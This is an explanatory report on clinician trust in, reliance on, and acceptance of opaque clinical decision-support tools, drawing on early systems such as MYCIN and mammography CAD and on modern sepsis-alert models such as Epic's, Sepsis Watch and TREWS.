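# Why clinicians accept or reject opaque machine-learning tools, and what transparency is required of those tools

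## What is opaque decision support, and what counts as accepting it?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a score, ranking, alert or recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. Much of this software now uses machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from past examples instead of following one that a person wrote. Hospitals use such tools to read scans and to flag patients who may be getting worse, and fertility clinics use them to rank embryos. A model is opaque when its user cannot follow how it turns inputs into an output, because the model is too complex or because its maker keeps it secret. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to see how each input changes the output.

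Whether a study finds that clinicians accept opaque tools depends a good deal on what it measured. A doctor can praise a tool in a questionnaire but never open it, or follow its advice despite distrusting it. Neither a doctor's opinion of a tool nor their use of it is enough to establish whether patients do better.

### From patient record to alert

Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic patient records, supplies hospitals with a proprietary model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the model.

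The 2018 version is a logistic regression. A model of this type multiplies each input (a temperature, say, or a laboratory result) by a fixed weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here the x's are the patient's values and the b's are the weights, which are set during training so that the probabilities fit the records of past patients. The 2022 version instead uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees whose outputs are added together. Each tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. At the four health systems in the study, the newer model was fine-tuned on local historical records before launch.

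Once in use, the software computes a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward. A score above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert. The clinician can see the alert and look up the patient's measurements in the record, but cannot see how the trees divide patients, what the local fine-tuning changed, or which past patients the model learned from.

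Even the model's final score is hard to interpret. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases, which was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A score of 25 is therefore well above the threshold at Michigan but well below it at Emory, and a doctor who moved between them couldn't tell this from the score alone.

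### Three sources of opacity

Complexity, commercial secrecy and missing information about training and testing can each make a tool opaque to clinicians, and all three apply to the sepsis model. Its older version is a logistic regression, which anyone with the weights could calculate by hand, so secrecy alone is enough to make it opaque. The newer version adds up the outputs of a great many decision trees, so it would still be hard to follow if it were published.

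Complexity can also make models opaque to the people who build them. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of the finished prediction function from the opacity of the learning process that produced it. In neural networks, the layered models behind most image readers, small differences in starting conditions can greatly change the course of training. Even an engineer with full access may therefore be unable to explain why training produced one function rather than another.

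Missing information is a separate problem, because it can persist even when the model itself is simple and public. A model's performance in testing is often reported as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported values between 0.83 and 0.86 for the newer sepsis model at three sites, but the source Wong and colleagues cite for those figures is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the model, and Wong and colleagues knew of no earlier outside test across several centres. Such a test was needed because outside tests of the older version had produced values from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient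 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification of opacity, the best known, divides it slightly differently. According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), Burrell distinguished deliberate concealment, the user's lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human-scale reasoning. Lack of technical knowledge depends on the reader more than on the tool, since a published regression formula is transparent to a statistician but may not be to a ward nurse. Burrell's practical point is that each form needs its own remedy, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this to the governance of AI. Publication removes secrecy, and testing supplies missing test results. Neither resolves complexity, which leaves a choice between a simpler model and a post hoc explanation,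 an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards.

### The main kinds of tool

Image readers have been studied the most. They take an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of a skin lesion and return a diagnosis, a probability or a highlighted region. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 88 of which concerned diagnostic interpretation. Risk-alert tools such as the sepsis model run continuously on the patient record and send alerts unprompted, often while the clinician is busy with someone else.

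Fertility clinics use software that scores and ranks embryos from photographs or time-lapse video, and an embryologist decides which to transfer first. The correct ranking is partly unknowable, because nobody learns how an embryo that stayed frozen would have developed.

Language-model assistants take questions in ordinary words and return a diagnosis, a plan or a draft note for the clinician to check and sign. An assistant that answers well does not always improve the clinician's own answers. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which access to a chatbot did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the chatbot alone outperformed them.

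### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Trust is an attitude. Most researchers start from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of it as the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves the person vulnerable. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they ask about it. Typically, people rate their agreement with statements such as "I believe in the system" on a questionnaire, and researchers average the ratings. Some philosophers object that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because an object cannot betray anyone.

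Reliance is behaviour: what the clinician does with the advice. For answers on a scale, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a dermatologist puts the chance that a mole is malignant at 40%, sees the tool's figure of 80%, and settles on 50%. The dermatologist has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points toward the tool's figure, so the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. For yes-or-no decisions, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the agreement fraction, which is the share of all decisions that match the tool's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the tool's answer. A high agreement fraction may mean only that the person's initial answers already matched the tool's.

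Researchers have often used "trust" to mean both an attitude towards a tool and reliance on it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments that set out to measure trust, one by counting how often people followed the machine and the other by survey. This inconsistent usage may partly explain the conflicting findings about whether transparency raises trust. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust explicitly, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour, and only 6 checked whether trust matched the tool's actual competence (some used more than one method).

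Stated trust and acceptance can diverge within a single session. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, a series of invented cases, each with a recommendation. Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half. This was a pilot with an online panel and no real patients, but it shows that a drop in stated trust need not lead to a refusal. Stated trust also varies with the kind of patient. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% of 57 acute-care clinicians expressed trust in AI for stable ward patients and 44% for critically ill ones.

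Acceptance is willingness to use a tool in practice. The best evidence of it is that staff still open the tool or respond to its alerts after the trial period ends. Installation figures are weak evidence because they record what hospitals bought. For example, 731 hospitals run the sepsis model, but that is little evidence that the nurses who receive its alerts accept it. Many studies also report an "acceptance rate" for single recommendations, which is a measure of reliance as this report uses the term.

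### Appropriate reliance: a hundred cases

None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was correct. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases with a yes-or-no diagnosis, the tool is right in 80 and the clinician, working alone, is right in 70. Both are right in 60 cases, only the tool in 20, only the clinician in 10, and neither in 10. A clinician who always follows the tool gets 80 right, and one who always ignores it gets 70. They disagree in 30 cases, and a clinician who sides with the tool in a random half of those gets 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 right on average. A clinician who makes the right choice in every disagreement gets 90.

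The cases in between follow from a short formula. Let *a* be the share of the 20 good corrections that the clinician adopts, and *b* the share of the 10 bad ones. Then

correct decisions = 60 + 20a + 10(1 − b) = 70 + 20a − 10b

A clinician who cannot tell good advice from bad accepts both at the same rate, so *a* equals *b* and the total is 70 + 10*a*. Relying more on the tool then helps, because this tool is more accurate than the clinician, but the total never exceeds the 80 that the tool achieves alone. The clinician and tool together can do better than that only if *a* exceeds *b* by enough, which requires the clinician to tell good advice from bad. A clinician who rejects all the bad advice but accepts only half of the good scores exactly 80.

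*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to divide up the shortfall. The clinician who tosses a coin scores 75, which is 15 below the best possible score. This clinician follows the tool in 15 disagreements, while a clinician who always chose correctly would follow it in 20. If the tool had been right in all 15, the score would have been 85. Following the tool too seldom therefore accounts for 5 of the lost correct decisions, and following it in the wrong cases accounts for the other 10. The framework bases the best possible score on the information the decision-maker has, so 90 is achievable only if something in each case shows whether the clinician or the tool is right.

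These figures are close to the results of a real experiment. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice that was deliberately wrong for 5 of the images. The right-hand column shows percentages calculated from their counts.

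| | Worked example | Küper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 60 | 53 |
| Only the tool right | 20 | 26 |
| Only the clinician right | 10 | 11 |
| Neither right | 10 | 10 |
| Result of ignoring the tool | 70 | 64 |
| Result of always following it | 80 | 79 |
| Result of choosing perfectly | 90 | 90 |
| Actual result with advice | – | 65 |

The tool raised the dermatologists' accuracy by about one percentage point, when it could have raised it by fifteen. When they were wrong and the tool was right, they adopted its answer in 10% of cases, a share researchers call relative AI reliance, which corresponds to *a*. When they were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their own answer in 86% of cases, which is relative self-reliance, or 1 − *b*. If they had tossed a coin at every disagreement, their accuracy would have been about 72%. However, the scoring counted answers near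 the middle of the scale as wrong, so a doctor who moved partway towards good advice could get no credit for it.

Researchers disagree on how to count cases in which the clinician and the tool make the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 10 of 22 studies used a traditional scheme that counts any wrong final answer matching wrong advice as over-reliance. Under that scheme, the clinician in the worked example who never looks at the tool over-relies on it 10 times. Another 10 studies used the relative measures, which exclude such cases because the advice changed nothing. These measures require a record of the clinician's opinion before the advice appears. Experiments can collect one, but a doctor who receives a sepsis alert before thinking about sepsis has no first opinion to record.

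### Explaining an output, explaining a model, disclosing performance

People who call for transparency may want different kinds of information. An explanation of one output covers why the tool gave a particular patient a particular score at that time. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, studied a tool that gives this kind of explanation at a Danish online psychiatry clinic. It estimates which of four treatments suits a patient, and shows how uncertain each estimate is and which questionnaire answers count for and against it. An explanation of the whole model covers how inputs affect outputs across all patients, as the list of weights does for a logistic regression.

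Disclosing performance means reporting how often the model is right, on which patients and by what measure, without explaining how it works. Jackson and colleagues group such figures with explanations of the whole model, but either can exist without the other, since a hospital can thoroughly test a secret model and a maker can publish every weight of an untested one. Explanations and performance figures also support different kinds of trust. Kelly and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it rests on reasoning that makes sense to the user, and extrinsic when it rests on test results or a record of past performance.

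A single performance figure can also mislead. Wong and colleagues report that at Michigan, 13% of the hospital visits in which the sepsis score crossed the 60% threshold involved sepsis. When each score above the threshold is counted separately, sepsis followed within four hours for only about 2%. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what a nurse experiences when an alert appears.

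In the worked example, performance figures would show that the tool is right in 80 cases and the clinician in 70. That is a good reason to follow the tool every time, which leads to 80 correct decisions. Getting the other 10 right requires information about the individual case. An explanation of the single output could provide it, but only if the explanation looks different when the tool is wrong.

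## Why did early systems that explained themselves go unused?

Programs that could explain their medical advice existed by the mid-1970s. The best known, MYCIN, was never used in routine care, although outside specialists rated its prescriptions slightly above those of Stanford University's experts. A generation later, software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms without giving reasons came to be used in most breast screening in the United States. The historical record only partly supports the common inference that workflow, payment and liability decide which tools doctors use and that explanation matters little.

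### Probabilities for abdominal pain

In 1971 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds tried out a program for acute abdominal pain, an emergency in which surgeons must decide quickly whether to operate. Doctors recorded symptoms and signs on a form, and the computer printed a probability for each of a short list of diseases. It used Bayes's theorem, which in its simplest form treats the findings as independent of one another within each disease:

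P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding₁ | disease) × P(finding₂ | disease) × …

The probabilities on the right come from counts of past patients. If a finding occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with harmless pain, its presence triples the odds of appendicitis relative to harmless pain.

In de Dombal's study of 304 patients, the program's most probable disease matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician to see each patient. Surgeons performed more than twenty operations that found nothing needing surgery; following the program would have led to six. But the team withheld the program's output from the clinicians to avoid influencing them, so the study measured only accuracy.

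*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared 4,075 patients seen before eight English centres introduced the program with 12,662 seen afterwards, when doctors could see its output. The first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Mortality fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

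A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the program's effect here, because much else was introduced with it. In four of the centres, some doctors got only the structured paper form. Their accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 45.7% at baseline and 64.8% for doctors who had both the form and the computer. More than half of the improvement therefore came with the form alone.

The program gave probabilities rather than reasons, and doctors used it steadily, at least while a funded trial supplied assistants to help run it. Of the 7,757 patients for whom the trial encouraged its use, doctors ran the program themselves for 44.5%, and a research assistant ran it for another 29.6%. In a survey afterwards, 94.3% of the users who responded wanted it more widely available. The main complaint, made by 30.3%, was that it was slow when they were busy. Only four people objected on principle.

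### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, built at Stanford, advised on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. It stored specialists' knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives a short example: if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of laboratory staining) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The number is a certainty factor, the strength of belief in the conclusion if the premises are definitely true. When the premises are uncertain, the program multiplies this factor by the strength of belief in them, so premises held at 0.5 would give *Neisseria* 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

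The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could conclude something about identity and tried to establish their premises. Each premise became a new goal with its own rules. When no rule could settle a point, the program prompted the doctor for an answer. It recorded every goal and rule as it went, and drew its explanations directly from that record.

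In an example from Scott and colleagues, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. A doctor who types WHY sees the rule behind the question. Under this rule, if the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient caught it outside hospital, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it belongs to the enterobacteria, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The program has already established the first three conditions. Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain of reasoning and shows that the program needs the family to identify the organism. HOW moves down the chain, to the rule that established the oxygen finding or to the doctor's earlier answer about the stain.

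These explanations were accurate, because they displayed the rules the program had applied, but they were shallow. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* points out that WHY could only mean "which rule needs this answer?", and that MYCIN held no justification for the rules themselves. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give the example of a rule for combining carbenicillin with another type of antibiotic. The rule didn't explain that the two drugs strengthen each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. A specialist would know that, but the doctors most in need of advice might not.

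### A good score and no users

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases. They collected ten prescriptions for each case: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and one each from five Stanford infectious-disease faculty, a specialist in training, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

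MYCIN's prescriptions received 52 favourable ratings out of 80 from the judges (65%), compared with an average of 55.5% for the faculty, 45% for the resident and 30% for the student. MYCIN and three of the five faculty members covered every treatable infection. However, the best faculty member received 50 favourable ratings, only two fewer than MYCIN, and the study used only ten cases. The judges saw the prescriptions in a standard format with no reasons attached, so the study did not test MYCIN's explanations.

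MYCIN's builders stopped active work on it in late 1978. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, they wrote that they stopped partly because two of their medical experts were leaving Stanford, money to extend the rules was hard to find, and they had become more interested in new research problems. But the program worked, and they could have tried it in a clinic at little extra cost. They didn't because they were sure that doctors would reject it.

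MYCIN's developers thought most physicians were content with their own choice of antibiotics. A doctor who did want advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already held on other Stanford computers. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the shared machine was busy. These reasons are plausible, but they are the developers' predictions. Doctors never had the chance to accept or reject MYCIN in daily practice, so it is weak evidence about how they respond to explanations.

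The group's next program, ONCOCIN, is more informative because doctors did use it. It entered limited use in Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981 and helped physicians follow experimental chemotherapy plans. Its screen copied the paper flow sheet that they already had to fill in, so typing replaced existing work instead of adding to it. A session took five to seven minutes. One area of the screen gave a brief justification for the recommended dose.

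The doctors complained about interruptions and about having to justify even small dose changes to the program. The builders fixed both problems, but it was a printer that immediately made the system more attractive, because it produced the visit note that doctors would otherwise have had to dictate. A 1982 editorial from the group was titled "Good Advice is Not Enough".

### What physicians asked for

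The same group believed strongly in explanation and in 1980 set out to learn whether physicians did too. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) had 146 physicians rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table gives a selection.

| The system should… | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
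| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

In Teach and Shortliffe's survey, physicians ranked explanation as the most important feature of a computer system that gives advice, and they did not insist that the system be perfect. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. Their data can't establish this, because they asked about imagined systems and did not observe anyone using a real one. Nearly half of the respondents had no experience with computers.

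The low rating for effort is surprising, because time was the main complaint about the Leeds program and was central to the builders' decision not to try MYCIN in a clinic. When asked separately about likely effects, the physicians also rated less efficient use of their time as the least likely of 17 possible problems. People may be poor at predicting how much a few extra minutes will bother them. But the respondents did not ignore convenience altogether, since their second-highest demand was for access at any time and place.

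The sample also leaned towards enthusiasts. Eighty-five of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors who returned the form, 41% of the 149 approached. Private practitioners had more negative expectations than academics, and many of these systems were meant to help ordinary practitioners.

Stated attitudes give some indication of behaviour. *Why doctors don't use computers* found that attitudes significantly affected how much physicians used a hospital information system. It also found that practising physicians worried more than students or residents about computers changing their professional role.

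### The "Greek Oracle"

Miller and Masarie made a similar complaint about the physician's role in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990). Both had worked on the diagnostic programs they criticised. INTERNIST-1, begun at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s, covered all of internal medicine. The physician entered a complete description of the case and waited for a diagnosis, as a visitor might consult an oracle. Miller and Masarie believed that this ambitious design had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic systems.

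*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes practical obstacles to using INTERNIST-1. A case took 60 to 90 minutes, much of it spent translating the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 terms. Only people with an account on a research computer at Stanford could run the program directly. Miller also came to think that it solved the wrong problem, because clinicians rarely lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard and usually want help with one part of it.

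The successor, Quick Medical Reference, kept the medical knowledge but changed the physician's role. A doctor could propose a diagnosis and see, within seconds or minutes, which of the patient's findings it accounted for, which expected findings were missing, and what to check next. This was also a kind of explanation, but of the doctor's diagnosis rather than the system's. The critique was therefore about who controls the reasoning, and adding reasons to a system's own diagnosis would not have answered it.

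### Marks without reasons

Computer-aided detection (CAD) of breast cancer required much less of its users. The software marks places on a mammogram that might be cancer, without giving reasons, and the radiologist looks at them again before deciding whether to recall the woman for more tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. Radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001, and for 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

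*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a 2003 test in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally been passed as negative, including 31 from women whose cancer was found before their next screening. The detection software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of those 31, but it also marked something in 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer. With the software, the radiologists caught 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, and recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer instead of 16.9%. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer in ordinary screening, so a rise in false alarms of that size would affect far more women than the rise in detection.

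In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined everyday practice using records of 222,135 women at 43 American facilities, seven of which had adopted computer-aided detection (CAD). At those seven, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that change could have been due to chance. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues acknowledged the debate over CAD's effectiveness but still expected it to become increasingly important.

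Constance Lehman and colleagues published a larger evaluation in 2015, covering 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* gives the results as a sensitivity of 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and a specificity of 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. By then most American screening had used the software for years, with no measurable benefit to the women screened. The same article cites a study by Onega and colleagues in which radiologists preferred a second reading by a colleague to CAD. Newer software has done better. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial in which AI-supported reading caught 80.5% of cancers and standard double reading caught 73.8%, with equal specificity,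 according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

### Did workflow, payment and liability matter more?

Of the three proposed reasons, poor fit with clinical workflow has the strongest support. MYCIN and ONCOCIN came from the same group and both gave reasons for their advice, but only ONCOCIN, which fitted into a clinic visit, was used in patient care. This is good evidence that explanations aren't enough to get a tool used if it takes an hour. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of workflow, though, because ONCOCIN also had oncologists among its designers, a staff member on hand to help, and users already committed to following written treatment plans.

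The timing of CAD's spread is consistent with payment having driven it, but American clinics were replacing film with digital mammography in the same years, which made the software easier to add. Payment is also a better explanation for why clinics buy a product than for whether radiologists heed its marks. These cases provide almost no evidence about liability. Teach and Shortliffe's respondents expected patients to blame computer systems for errors, but on balance doubted that serious legal problems would follow. Yu and colleagues only listed the legal implications of MYCIN as an open question.

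CAD is also a poor test of whether doctors need explanations, because a radiologist can check a mark by looking at that part of the image. A physician who doubts a recommended antibiotic has no comparable way to check it, and much the same is true of the sepsis scores used in hospitals today. CAD's success may show only that people will do without explanations when they can judge the output themselves.

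Some early systems that explained themselves were used. *Data Processing and Text Mining Technologies on Electronic Medical Records* reports that DXplain, a program from Massachusetts General Hospital that lists possible diagnoses and justifies them, has been widely used in American hospitals since 1986. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, warned against the common complaint that nobody used such programs. No single system dominated, but diagnostic systems, many of them simple, had become common. A history based on MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 omits most of those systems, along with any opaque programs that failed and were never written about.

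None of these cases compares the same tool with and without its explanations among similar doctors doing the same work. MYCIN's builders assumed through the 1970s that explanation was crucial to acceptance, but they conceded that they could not prove it without a controlled study in a working clinic.

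## Why do hospital staff use some tools and drop others?

Since 2018, hospitals have put opaque tools into daily use on a far larger scale than MYCIN's builders ever did, and researchers have recorded how staff responded. None of these deployments was the controlled study that MYCIN's builders thought necessary. Three American sepsis tools come closest to one, because they did the same job but staff responded to them very differently.

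### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the 2018 version of Epic's sepsis model before outsiders had adequately tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the developer's figure. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

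The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one true case. Doctors gave most of those 843 patients timely antibiotics without the model's help. Only 183 flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely treatment.

Epic defined sepsis differently from the 2021 study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors said that the company's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the author considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

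The 2018 model also took antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards partly reflects that suspicion. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) gives the model's reported accuracy as 87% overall, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture.

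According to the same article, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. The article attributes this as much to workload and alert fatigue (people stop attending to alerts when most are false) as to the model's failings. The figure doesn't show that staff objected to the model's opacity. If the alerts there were as unreliable as at Michigan, it was sensible for nurses to ignore most of them, and explaining each alert would have given them more to read.

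Epic's 2022 version of its sepsis model addressed the earlier criticisms of method. Wong and colleagues found that it outperformed the original at all four health systems they studied, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Unlike the original, it also kept most of its accuracy when they counted only scores from before clinicians had recognised sepsis.

The number of false alarms stayed high. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. In another hospital population, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but can't make the remaining ones more accurate.

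Hospitals may keep using a tool that performs badly. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. All four systems in the 2026 study had used it for live alerts until the new version arrived, and they could not pause the alerts for a silent test because patient care depended on them.

### Sepsis Watch: a nurse makes the call

An earlier pop-up sepsis warning at Duke University's health system had failed. It fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and clinicians cancelled 86% of the notifications. In 2016 a group of front-line physicians proposed trying again. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) both built and evaluated the resulting tool, Sepsis Watch, which they describe in *The Human Body is a Black Box*.

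Its model is a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in sequence, and it computes a risk score every hour for each adult patient. The emergency doctors never see the score. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team, which attends to patients who suddenly get worse, watches a list on an iPad. Patients with a risk above 60% appear in red, and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black. The nurse telephones the emergency doctor about each of them, and the doctor decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis. If so, the nurse uses the app to check that staff complete each step of the treatment.

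The team decided not to explain the scores. American hospitals must report how well they follow a standard sepsis protocol. The protocol is the same whatever caused the sepsis, so knowing why the score was high would not change the treatment. Experts also disagree about what sepsis is, and often about whether a given patient has it, so it is unclear what a correct explanation would contain.

The Duke team tried to win clinicians' confidence without explaining the model's scores. They trained the model on Duke's own patients and compared it with the scores that other hospitals used. Clinicians reviewed patient charts to help set the alert threshold. For three months before launch, the tool ran silently, visible only to four clinical experts who had helped design it and later helped train others. The team presented both successes and failures at staff meetings. They also gave staff a one-page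 sheet, modelled on a drug label, that listed the model's test results and the settings where nobody should use it. They stated on the sheet that the model gives no rationale for a high score.

Only about 20% of the alerts above the 60% threshold were correct, so doctors still received many calls about patients without sepsis. Nurses began reading the patient's record before telephoning, because they expected the doctor to ask questions. The designers had not planned this step, which one nurse called "due diligence". It meant that the doctor got reasons from a colleague, and these concerned the patient rather than the model. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need explanation even though the model's outputs do not, and that connecting the two takes much work. Duke created a full-time post to help staff use the tool.

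This evidence comes from 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. It shows that staff built the tool into their routine and may have trusted the model too much before adjusting. But the paper doesn't report how often doctors agreed with the nurse, and it came out before the team had results for patients.

### TREWS: an alert that asks for an answer

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, sends its alerts directly to the treating clinician through the electronic record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the page the clinician sees, which lists the measurements the model used and stars the most important. To choose which to star, the software replaces each of the patient's values in turn with the population average and recalculates the risk. Lactate, for example, gets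 a star if replacing the patient's level with the average would change the risk a great deal. The page then prompts the clinician to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives.

Over two years at five hospitals, the sepsis alert tool TREWS screened 469,419 patient visits and issued alerts for 31,591, about 7% of them. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. With most other systems, users respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts, or the hospital needs dedicated staff to handle them. But clinicians using TREWS confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

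Whether an alert got a prompt response depended more on who received it than on the patient's condition. Emergency clinicians and clinicians who had recently used the system were the most likely to respond promptly, and many alerts in the previous day made a prompt response less likely.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at one of the hospitals and found little sign that TREWS's partial explanation of each alert had led them to accept the system. They had too little time to explore features such as the stars. Some wrongly believed that the system only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. The clinicians were curious about the model but didn't think understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decision.

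Clinicians trusted TREWS, a sepsis alert system, partly because they had seen how it behaved with different kinds of patient and because colleagues or department heads had recommended it. Some wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled their own. Clinicians could also check an alert by examining the patient. At their request, the developers had programmed TREWS to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so there was usually something for the doctor to find. This delay gave up some of the early warning a prediction model is meant to give. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, the clinicians suggested trial evidence or seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

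The interviewees were experienced users who had agreed to take part, and the interviewers belonged to the research team. People also don't always know what influences them, so the stars may have reassured clinicians who rarely examined them.

### Did patients do better?

Roy Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes after Implementation of the TREWS*, examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the TREWS alert system had flagged before anyone ordered antibiotics. After statistical adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent about one death for every 30 such patients.

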